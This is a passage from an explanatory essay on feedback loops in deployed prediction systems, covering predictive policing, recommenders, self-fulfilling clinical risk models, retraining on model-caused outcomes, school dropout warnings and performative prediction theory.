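The loop runs much faster when the software discounts or drops old incidents, because the early records no longer stabilize the split of patrols. PredPol does both, giving recent crimes more weight and training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimates of daily drug incidents in two districts of Oakland, California: 3.69 in one and 2.82 in the other. Under their standard that patrols should be proportional to crime, the busier district should get 56.7% of them.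 In the simulation, its share approached 100% within 1,000 days.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and these reports can bring the allocation of patrols much closer to correct. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, the paper's formula for the urn without forgetting gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols in the long run, which is still about three percentage points too many.

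To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues have the software ignore more of the incidents that patrols find in heavily patrolled districts. If a share x of patrols goes to A, it discards a share x of the incidents found in A and a share 1 − x of those found in B. New records then arrive at these rates:

A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both lines, so the records accumulate in the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B. In the equal-rates example, new records would split 50:50 and gradually outweigh the 60:40 start. In 300 simulations of a year of policing with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones stayed around the right split, though with a lot of noise.

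This reweighting can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there is nothing to reweight. It also assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate everywhere. If officers search people more readily in one district, the corrected record will still be wrong.

The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Pagan and colleagues describe a model of inspections in which incidents rise at sites that inspectors neglect and fall at sites they visit. If patrols deter crime similarly, the loop could partly correct itself.

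### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland figures came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who warned about PredPol in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime and counted how often it would have targeted each part of the city in 2011. They compared the records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey, which doesn't depend on where police patrol.

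Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, despite similar estimated rates of drug use in the two groups.

So far there is no loop, because the algorithm's predictions didn't affect the records. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the increased counts back into it. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest kept growing. This shows clearly how the loop would work, but the 20% was an assumption.

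Oakland didn't use PredPol. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the software doesn't predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. It uses reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum responded that some communities report less crime to the police than others, so records of reported crime are biased too. The Oakland data also included incidents that never led to an arrest, so they resembled PredPol's data more than critics had assumed.

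Unequal reporting can send patrols to the wrong places, but it doesn't create a runaway loop by itself, because a victim can report a stolen car whether or not an officer is nearby. MacDonald's reply is therefore a reasonable answer to the worry about runaway feedback, but a much weaker one to the worry about bias.

The one field experiment is a trial of predictive policing in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from the trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Founders of PredPol, a predictive policing company, took part in the research. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target squares, made by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The map was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which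 they had.

The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on days with the algorithm's map. But arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to the algorithm choosing squares with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both kinds of map in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

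That is decent evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either kind of map was fair, and the paper includes the caveat that its analysis can't determine whether the arrests themselves were biased. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide a feedback loop. If patrols led officers to record more crimes and make more arrests in the same squares, the ratio could stay the same.

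The trial was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within the same division, so crimes found on one day could enter the data behind both maps on later days. A distortion that built up over months would affect both sides of the comparison. Researchers would need to keep some divisions on one method and some on the other for a long time to detect it.

The Markup later examined 5.9 million real predictions that PredPol made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and early 2021. The most heavily targeted areas tended to have larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their cities or counties as a whole. But in the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

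This is evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests, since a prediction that doesn't change arrests can't create extra arrest records. It may also mean that officers ignored the software. Nearly every department refused to release data on how officers had responded to individual predictions. The evidence that PredPol concentrated on poor and non-white areas is fairly strong, but the evidence for a runaway loop comes mostly from mathematics and simulations.

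Some police forces have stopped using PredPol. Mic reported that Richmond, California, didn't renew its contract because it found no evidence that the software was working, and the Los Angeles predictions that The Markup analysed end in April 2020. Predictive policing more broadly continues. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, still ranks it among the most debated policing strategies.

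Some newer tools choose people instead of places. In September 2026, a post under Techdirt's *predictive policing* tag cited an investigation by the news outlet 404 Media into US Border Patrol units. These units analyse people's financial activity and other data to pick out drivers, and local police then pull them over without suspecting them of a specific crime. The units have the same problem as the lender, because a search may turn up something illegal, but nobody learns what police would have found in the cars they let pass. A high success rate among the stops would therefore be little evidence of how many smugglers the units miss.

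### Clicks on things people never saw

Recommenders have far more missing outcomes than lenders or police forces, because a site can show each person only a tiny fraction of what it has. Suppose a video site shows every new video to 20 people and drops it if nobody clicks. If 6% of viewers would click on a certain video, the chance that none of the first 20 do is

(1 − 0.06)^20 ≈ 0.29

So the site drops 29% of such videos because of bad luck, and it can't discover the mistake because it collects no more data on them. A dull video that happens to get two early clicks goes out to more people, who mostly ignore it, and the site soon lowers its estimate. The site therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. If the engineers check predictions against clicks on the videos people see, the system will seem to be getting more accurate.

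Showing a few videos at random would reveal some of these mistakes. But a recommender may also change what people want, and then later data can't recover the missing outcomes. Pagan and colleagues tested this in another version of their recommender simulation, in which recommendations pulled users' interests towards what the system showed them. Users whose interest in an item started above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, tended to get the recommendation and become more interested, while those who started below 0.5 tended not to get it and lost interest. Two groups that started with average interests of 0.7 and 0.3 ended up close to opposite extremes.

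If the site then showed the item to everyone as a test, the clicks would confirm that one group loved it and the other had no interest, but not that the groups had once been much closer together. The simulation doesn't show how much this happens in practice, because it had the influence built in and included only one item.

Recommendations can also add misleading records. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from how often people searched for flu-related terms, and its estimates were consistently too high from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac recount that many people blame a change to Google's recommendations, which began suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. Flu Trends then counted those searches as signs of illness.

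## Can a prediction stay accurate while its use does harm?

Google Flu Trends went wrong partly because its records were misleading, but a model can also do harm in a hospital that records every outcome correctly. A prediction may influence the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performativity, and this can make a harmful model look accurate. In the earlier ECMO example, patients with a low predicted chance of survival didn't get ECMO and died, as predicted.

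*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise account of when this happens. It considers a hospital that has always given a treatment to everyone with a certain condition, or to no one, and now uses a model to decide who gets it. The paper calls the model harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one. It calls the model self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, stays the same or rises once the hospital starts using it. This second definition is broad enough to include a model that doctors ignore, since its AUC stays the same. The worrying case is a model that meets both definitions.

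### Treating the wrong patients

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer, which is meant to ease symptoms but has side effects. Experts advise a hospital to treat fewer of these patients. The hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all.

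Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. These numbers are invented:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 | 25 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 105 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with fast tumours.

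Before: ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) ≈ 0.60

After: ½ × (70/95 + 75/105) ≈ 0.73

Under the new policy, 25 more patients die, but the model's AUC rises considerably. The model had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than the others, and the policy widened that gap. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was doing well, though it might notice the problem if it also counted deaths.

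The main theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues shows that this isn't a quirk of the numbers. It makes three assumptions:

- The old policy treated everyone or no one.
- The new policy treats one group and not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, a sizeable class of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. In particular, suppose a treatment helps every group and the hospital used to give it to everyone. If the hospital now limits it to patients with a good predicted outcome, the patients who lose it do worse and the AUC rises. (The proof also requires that some patients in each group have the outcome and some don't.)

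These conditions don't include the model's accuracy before deployment, so excellent results in earlier tests don't protect against harm. The effect doesn't depend on extreme treatments either. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

Doctors sometimes use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook on the grounds that more treatment would be futile. If it is futile, withholding it doesn't shorten anyone's survival. But a high AUC doesn't show that it is, because patients with poor scores would tend to die sooner whether the treatment was futile or could have helped them but was withheld.

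### When a useful alert looks worse

Now take a hospital that gives no one a preventive drug. A model sorts its patients into 100 at high risk, of whom 40 have a heart attack, and 100 at low risk, of whom 5 do. The hospital starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, and their heart attacks fall from 40 to 10. (These numbers are invented too.)

Before: ½ × (40/45 + 95/155) ≈ 0.75

After: ½ × (10/15 + 95/185) ≈ 0.59

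The model has helped to prevent 30 heart attacks, but its AUC has dropped from respectable to poor, so a hospital that judged it by its AUC might switch it off. A better drug would lower the AUC further. If the drug cut the high-risk group's heart attacks to 2, fewer than in the low-risk group, the AUC would be about 0.39, well below chance. The low-blood-pressure alert described earlier had the same problem, except that here the ranking gets worse as well as the calibration.

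A rise in AUC can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now. The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. Because the old policy treated both groups the same way, the model changes the treatment of only one group, so we can work out which group's outcomes changed and in which direction.

| Old policy | New policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
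|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row and the heart drug in the bottom one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, if a hospital adopted it without proper testing. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

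### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is more informative than AUC in both examples. If the radiotherapy model was well calibrated at first, it predicted 50% survival for fast tumours, and now only 25% of those patients survive. The heart model predicted a 40% risk, and now 10% of the high-risk group have a heart attack. The mismatch is a sign that something changed, and its direction shows whether patients did better or worse than predicted.

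van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more surprising result about models whose calibration doesn't change. For each group of patients,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where the change in treatment is 1 if the group starts getting it, −1 if it stops and 0 otherwise. If the model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, the left-hand side is zero for every group. So either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on it. Steady calibration, which most hospitals would find reassuring, means that using the model made no difference to the outcome it predicts.

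The paper calls such models useless for making decisions, which is too strong. If the hospital had instead given radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the AUC and calibration would not have changed. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them, as the experts had wanted.

The result also depends on having only two groups, each with its own predicted risk. A real model often gives the same score to many different kinds of patient. Suppose it assigns a 40% risk to two groups of 100 people each, and a drug lowers the event rate to 20% in one group and raises it to 60% in the other. There are still 80 events among the 200 people, so calibration remains perfect even though the drug helped one group and hurt the other. With more than two groups, steady calibration guarantees only that the average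 outcome at each score hasn't changed.

### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption of a uniform past policy is probably the hardest to meet. Doctors usually use their own judgment about whom to treat, and rarely treat everyone or no one. If they were already treating some groups and not others, a model can lead them to start treating one group and stop treating another. One group may then gain while the other loses, and a single change in AUC can't show both. This applies to the sepsis alerts discussed earlier, since clinicians were treating many patients before any alert.

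Most real models also use many features and produce a range of scores. The same mechanism should often still apply, because withholding a helpful treatment from low-ranked patients tends to widen the gap between them and everyone else. But this is no longer guaranteed, because some low-ranked patients may have depended on the treatment much more than others, and withdrawing it could change their order of risk enough to lower the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

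These limits don't make the AUC a reliable safety check, since one realistic example is enough to show that it can rise while patients do worse. The limits matter more for the table, which a hospital shouldn't use to diagnose harm unless its situation is close to the one in the theorem. Even the warning from calibration can mislead, because outcomes may have changed for some other reason, such as a new drug or a bad winter.

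### Retraining on outcomes that a model caused

After retraining, calibration may no longer show any sign of the harm. If engineers refit the radiotherapy model to the new records, it will predict 70% survival for slow tumours and 25% for fast ones. It will then be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.73, and the case for withholding treatment from fast tumours will look stronger than before.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this feedback loop over many rounds, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in which about 10% of patients died. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulated doctors believed it and switched to palliative care. The patient then died, and the record showed a correct prediction. After each round, the simulation retrained the model on these records and reset its threshold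 to flag 20% of recorded survivors.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, 1,000 patients arrive each year, and 900 of them would survive with treatment. The model flags 180 of those 900, a false positive rate of 20%. All 180 die, which leaves 720 survivors in the records. To flag 20% of those survivors, engineers lower the threshold enough to include another 144 patients. The next year the model flags 324 of the 900 patients who could have survived, or 36%, and the year after that 49%.

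The model ranks patients in the same order throughout, so its AUC on patients it hasn't affected stays the same. Because every patient it flagged died, it would look very accurate on the hospital's own records.

The full simulation behaved similarly for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Over 50 updates, the AUC on untouched test cases held steady while the false positive rate kept climbing and calibration got worse. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the damage did show up in the AUC. When Adam and colleagues went through the data year by year, a random forest retrained on the altered records had a lower AUC than one trained on the first two years and never updated. Without the feedback, regular retraining had been clearly better than not updating the model.

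They recommend monitoring the false positive rate instead, which is sensible but difficult. The simulation kept a clean set of test cases that showed who would have survived. A hospital can't know this, because a death after an unnecessary switch to palliative care looks like a correctly predicted death. It could test the model on records from before deployment, but those become outdated.

Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case. In the simplified version, deaths jump from 100 to 280 in the first year, which any hospital would notice. The false positive rate grew more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Retraining without any of the patients the model had flagged also helped, and worked almost as well as removing exactly the false records.

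Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), adds that a silent trial, like the one of Epic's sepsis model, can't detect this problem because the feedback starts only when doctors act on the scores. The initial threshold that gave the best F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, had a false positive rate of 19%. Starting with a threshold that had a 9% rate led to a better model over the following years because it put fewer false deaths into the records.

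Retraining can also make a working model less accurate, because patients it helped save look like false alarms in the new data. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) simulated this effect using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, retraining a mortality model once lowered its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, by 9% to 39%. Models can also interfere with each other. A mortality model built after the hospital had started using an alert for kidney injury lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

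These results come from simulations and depend heavily on how often doctors follow a model and how much good it does. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to estimate this for a real alert. CHARTwatch has warned staff about deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts. The simulation that best matched their findings assumed that an alert saved the patient about 10% of the time. They concluded that any one retraining there would change the AUC by less than 2%, which is much milder than the worst case, although the changes would add up.

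### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin schools

A model can also stay accurate because people are unable to do much with its predictions. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared its predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students.

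DEWS ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But the state ran it to prevent dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating prophecy" that prompts a school to help a student who then graduates.

To find out whether this happened, they compared 1,888 students near the cutoff that DEWS used to assign labels. Students just on either side of it were nearly identical, but schools were advised to prioritise those with the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could be zero.

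The effect could also be substantial, since five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Nearly a decade of data wasn't enough to tell whether the warnings worked. The study also provides little evidence about students far from the cutoff, including those at the highest risk.

The accuracy figures don't show whether schools were helping high-risk students graduate. An earlier study had estimated an AUC of 0.86, and we would expect a fall to 0.80 if schools were doing this, but also if the model did less well on new students. DEWS scores were also too pessimistic, which could in principle be a sign of success. But about 80% of White students with scores around 0.35 graduated, and that 45-point error is far too large to be explained by a label that changed graduation rates by perhaps 5 points.

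One likely reason for the weak result is that a school can't tell from a label how to help a student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. The scores may also have sent help to the wrong students. Non-White students with the same 80% graduation rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school that went strictly by score would have helped the White students first.

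Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether individual predictions were needed. They built a model that used only facts about a student's school and district. Of the 11% of students it ranked lowest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the lowest 11% under a model that also used individual facts. The individual model was more accurate, but both groups had plenty of room to improve. If an intervention raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate, it does equally well with either list. This result depends heavily on that assumption, and the simpler model would overlook struggling students in good schools. Still, five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, which suggests that finding students who need help was not the main difficulty.

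### Predicting what treatment would do

A risk score estimates who will do badly if treatment practice stays the same. To choose a treatment, doctors need to know who would do better with it. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong et al., 2024) therefore recommends models that predict a patient's outcome under each available option. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 70% survival with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 50% with treatment and 25% without it for fast-growing ones. Doctors would then know to treat the patients with fast-growing tumours. A patient could also weigh the extra chance of survival against the side effects, which a single risk score doesn't allow.

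These models are harder to build because the people who got a treatment usually differ from those who didn't. For example, older people with lung cancer are less likely to get surgery and also tend to die sooner, so comparing the two groups directly makes surgery look better than it is. Researchers can correct for age by comparing patients of similar ages. But if doctors also considered frailty and nobody recorded it, researchers can't correct for it in the same way, and a larger dataset won't help. Random assignment avoids the problem, but most individual trials are too small to show how the effect varies with many patient characteristics.

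The hospital in the example always gave every patient radiotherapy, so no analysis of its records could reveal that survival without it would be 25%. To learn that, the hospital would need a trial or data from hospitals that treat patients differently. The remedy is therefore hardest to apply under a uniform treatment policy, which is also the condition that makes the theorem easy to prove.

Researchers can use an existing randomised trial of a treatment to test a model's advice about it before any doctor follows that advice. They pick out the patients whose random assignment matched what the model would have recommended, and calculate how well those patients did. This assumes that doctors would always take the advice, which they won't. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomises which groups of clinicians can see the model. Where such a trial is cheap,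 they think an ordinary risk model may be good enough to start with, because the trial will measure directly whether patients do better.

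## Does repeated retraining settle down or run away?

In the intensive-care simulation, false alarms became more common with every round of retraining. But in one version of the recommender simulation, new click records removed almost all of an initial error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of when such a loop settles.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed probability distribution, D. Their theory replaces it with D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. A bank with a strict credit model charges different interest rates from a bank with a lenient one, and so it sees different defaults. Retraining then follows this rule:

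θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. The paper calls this rule repeated risk minimisation.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is judged on the data it would produce if deployed.

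Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that responds to forecasts. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts a chance of heads of 0.5 + θX. The true chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast pulls the coin along. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, this gives:

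| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Forecast of heads when X = +1 | 75% | 83% |
| True chance of heads when X = +1 | 75% | 77% |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model is overconfident but has lower error because its bolder forecasts make the coin more predictable. In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways to achieve low error "learning" and "steering". They also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it.

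A model can be stable and still do harm. The retrained radiotherapy model in the last section was stable, because retraining it again would have changed nothing, yet survival with fast tumours had fallen from 50% to 25%. That fall made its squared error lower than when everyone got treatment, because a 25% chance of survival is easier to predict than a 50% chance. This theory defines both stability and optimality in terms of prediction error, not how many patients live.

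### When retraining converges

The main theorem depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity** is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
- **Smoothness** is how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. (A lower number means a smoother loss.)
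- **Strong convexity** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

To see why, suppose the model changes by one unit. The data move by at most the sensitivity, so the slope of the loss changes by at most sensitivity × smoothness. If the loss curves sharply, a small change in slope moves its lowest point only slightly. The retrained model therefore moves by at most

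sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

If this ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original distance is left. If the ratio is above 1, each change in the model can cause a bigger one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak, so it matters less which one an operator finds.

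They prove that dropping any one of the assumptions allows cases where retraining never settles. One of their examples can be adapted to traffic. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the chance of a jam on a certain road, and drivers avoid the road if the forecast is 50% or higher. The service starts by forecasting 0%, so everyone takes the road and it jams. After retraining, the forecast is 100%, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. The next forecast is 0%, and the cycle repeats. The low-blood-pressure alert described at the start had the same problem.

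No stable forecast exists here, because raising the forecast from 49% to 50% changes what every driver does, which makes the sensitivity effectively infinite. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining can also fail to reach stability when the operator sees outcomes only for cases above a threshold. The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever the operator deployed before it. The next section drops that assumption.

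### A stable signal inside a strong loop

Weak influence is an odd thing to assume about a recommender, whose whole purpose is to affect what people watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the influence to be strong and assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model:

expected outcome = αf* + βf

For a video site, f is the predicted watch time and αf* is the stable signal, the minutes people would watch if the predictions had no influence. The site shows videos with higher predicted watch times more prominently, so each predicted minute adds β minutes of actual watching.

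Engineers can restrain the predictions by adding a penalty, δf², to the squared error. If people watch m minutes on average, the prediction that minimises (f − m)² + δf² is m/(1 + δ). Each retraining therefore gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

Take a video with a stable signal of 10 minutes and a first prediction of 0.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, no penalty | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
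| β = 1.2, no penalty | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | Grows without limit |
| β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | 6.7 | 12 | 16.3 | 33.3 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the long-run value by β/(1 + δ), so predictions settle if β is positive and smaller than 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ makes them settle for any positive β.

But the penalised model settles on a wrong prediction. When it predicts 33.3 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 minutes. The model also isn't performatively stable in the earlier sense, because retraining it without the penalty would make its predictions grow again.

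Hardt answers that retraining preserves the ranking of videos even though it distorts the absolute numbers. A video with a stable signal of 20 would settle at 66.7, still twice as high as the first, which is enough for a site that only has to rank videos. This works if promotion affects every video equally. If a better video has a stable signal of 12 but promoting it has less effect, with β = 0.5, then by Hardt's formula for unequal feedback it settles at 12/(1.5 − 0.5) = 12, far below the 33.3 of the worse video. Promotion probably helps some videos much more than others, so this seriously limits the claim that retraining finds the best ones.

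Instead of adding a penalty, engineers can rescale all predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking under equal positive feedback of any strength, but recovery can be slow. If clicks depend 90% on the site's ranking and 10% on quality, the proof guarantees that the error shrinks by about a tenth per round, so cutting it tenfold could take 22 retrainings.

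### Measuring the feedback from successive updates

The same equations let engineers estimate β. In the first row of the table, the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, and 5/10 gives β = 0.5. With a penalty, they also have to multiply by 1 + δ. The third row gives

(12 − 6.67) / (6.67 − 0) × 1.5 = 1.2

Once they know β, they can also calculate the stable signal. In the first row it is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. They don't have to wait for the predictions to settle, and the method works even in the second row, where the predictions never settle.

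Hardt suggests using these numbers to go directly to the stable model, which is sensible when β is below 1. When β is 1.2, the unpenalised stable prediction is 10/(1 − 1.2) = −50 minutes. That solves the equation, but watch time can't be negative, and ranking by such predictions would put the best videos last.

The estimate of β also assumes that nothing else changes between updates. Suppose a new fashion raises the stable signal from 10 to 12 before the second retraining. The first row then goes from 10 to 17 instead of 15, and the engineers get a β of 0.7. Hardt notes that two updates can't separate feedback from drift without further assumptions about how the surroundings change.

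### A stable error survives too

In the equations, the stable signal is whatever part of the measured target is independent of the model. Hardt suggests that it might be a video's quality, but it doesn't have to be, and it can include measurement error.

Suppose 4 of the 10 stable minutes come from people who fell asleep with autoplay on. With β = 0.5, the prediction still settles at 20 minutes, of which 8 are due to the sleepers. Another video has a stable signal of 8 minutes, all from people who are awake and enjoying it. Its prediction settles at 16 minutes, so it stays ranked second, even though it has 8 waking minutes and the first video has only 6. More retraining won't correct the ranking, because the sleepers are there in every round.

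The health-cost algorithm would probably have had the same problem. Spending on Black patients was lower regardless of the algorithm, so a model retrained on costs would have learned that pattern again each time. Retraining can remove the effects of a bad starting point, but it cannot distinguish a stable outcome from a persistent error in measuring it.

### Stability as an average over many models

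Cutoffs like the 50% in the traffic example are common in medicine and education, so the original theorem doesn't cover many real systems. Even without cutoffs, a single stable model may be too hard to compute when the influence is strong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. That problem probably has no efficient algorithm.

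Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by giving up on a single model. Their result is about an algorithm's regret, which after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model, chosen with hindsight, on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so average regret per round goes to zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, achieves sublinear regret for many losses. So does retraining on all data collected so far, if the loss is strongly convex.

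They prove that if an operator picks at random from the T models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, however the models influence the data. "Stable" here means that, averaged over all the data the mixture produces, no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss.

In the traffic example, suppose the service retrains on every day so far instead of only the latest one, so its forecast is the share of past days with a jam. After a first forecast of 0%, the forecasts are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, then continue to approach 50%. The road jams about every other day. No constant forecast would have done noticeably better on those days, so the mixture of forecasts is close to stable, but drivers learn almost nothing from it and half the jams remain.

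With the mixture, two students with identical records could get different predictions because the system randomly drew a different model for each. A school might find this hard to justify to parents.

The method may also need a great many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer. The number grows roughly with the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, so each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of deployments. This is a big improvement for small models, but a large neural network has billions of parameters, and nobody could deploy that many versions. The paper also shows that when the influence is weak enough, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives one stable model,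 as in the older theory.

### How strongly a search ranking moves clicks

The strength of the influence in practice determines how much of this theory an operator needs. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured that influence for web search. In the study, 85 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their search results before the page appeared. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid adverts and shopping boxes, or combined such changes. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks from five months of everyday searches, nearly all on Google.

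Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place but 24% when it was one place lower. It lost more than half its clicks when it was two places lower. On the small share of searches where Google showed a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a one-place demotion together cut the top result's clicks by 66%.

The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical of Google's users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a two-place drop, which makes the result more credible. The effect is too large to treat as a small correction.

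In every order tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. An engineer who sorted results by raw clicks would tend to keep the existing order. Relevance still mattered, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the usual second or third result did when the extension moved it to first place.

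When a ranking is retrained on clicks, a bad initial order can last indefinitely, so retraining may never find the best item. Suppose result A gets 15 clicks per 100 searches on merit and result B gets 10, and first place adds 20 clicks. If A is first, it gets 35 and B gets 10. If B is first, it gets 30 and A gets 15, so B stays first. In Hardt's model, a slightly higher prediction brings a slightly larger boost, so an item that is only slightly better still ends up ahead over time. But in a ranked list, even the smallest lead brings the whole advantage of first place.

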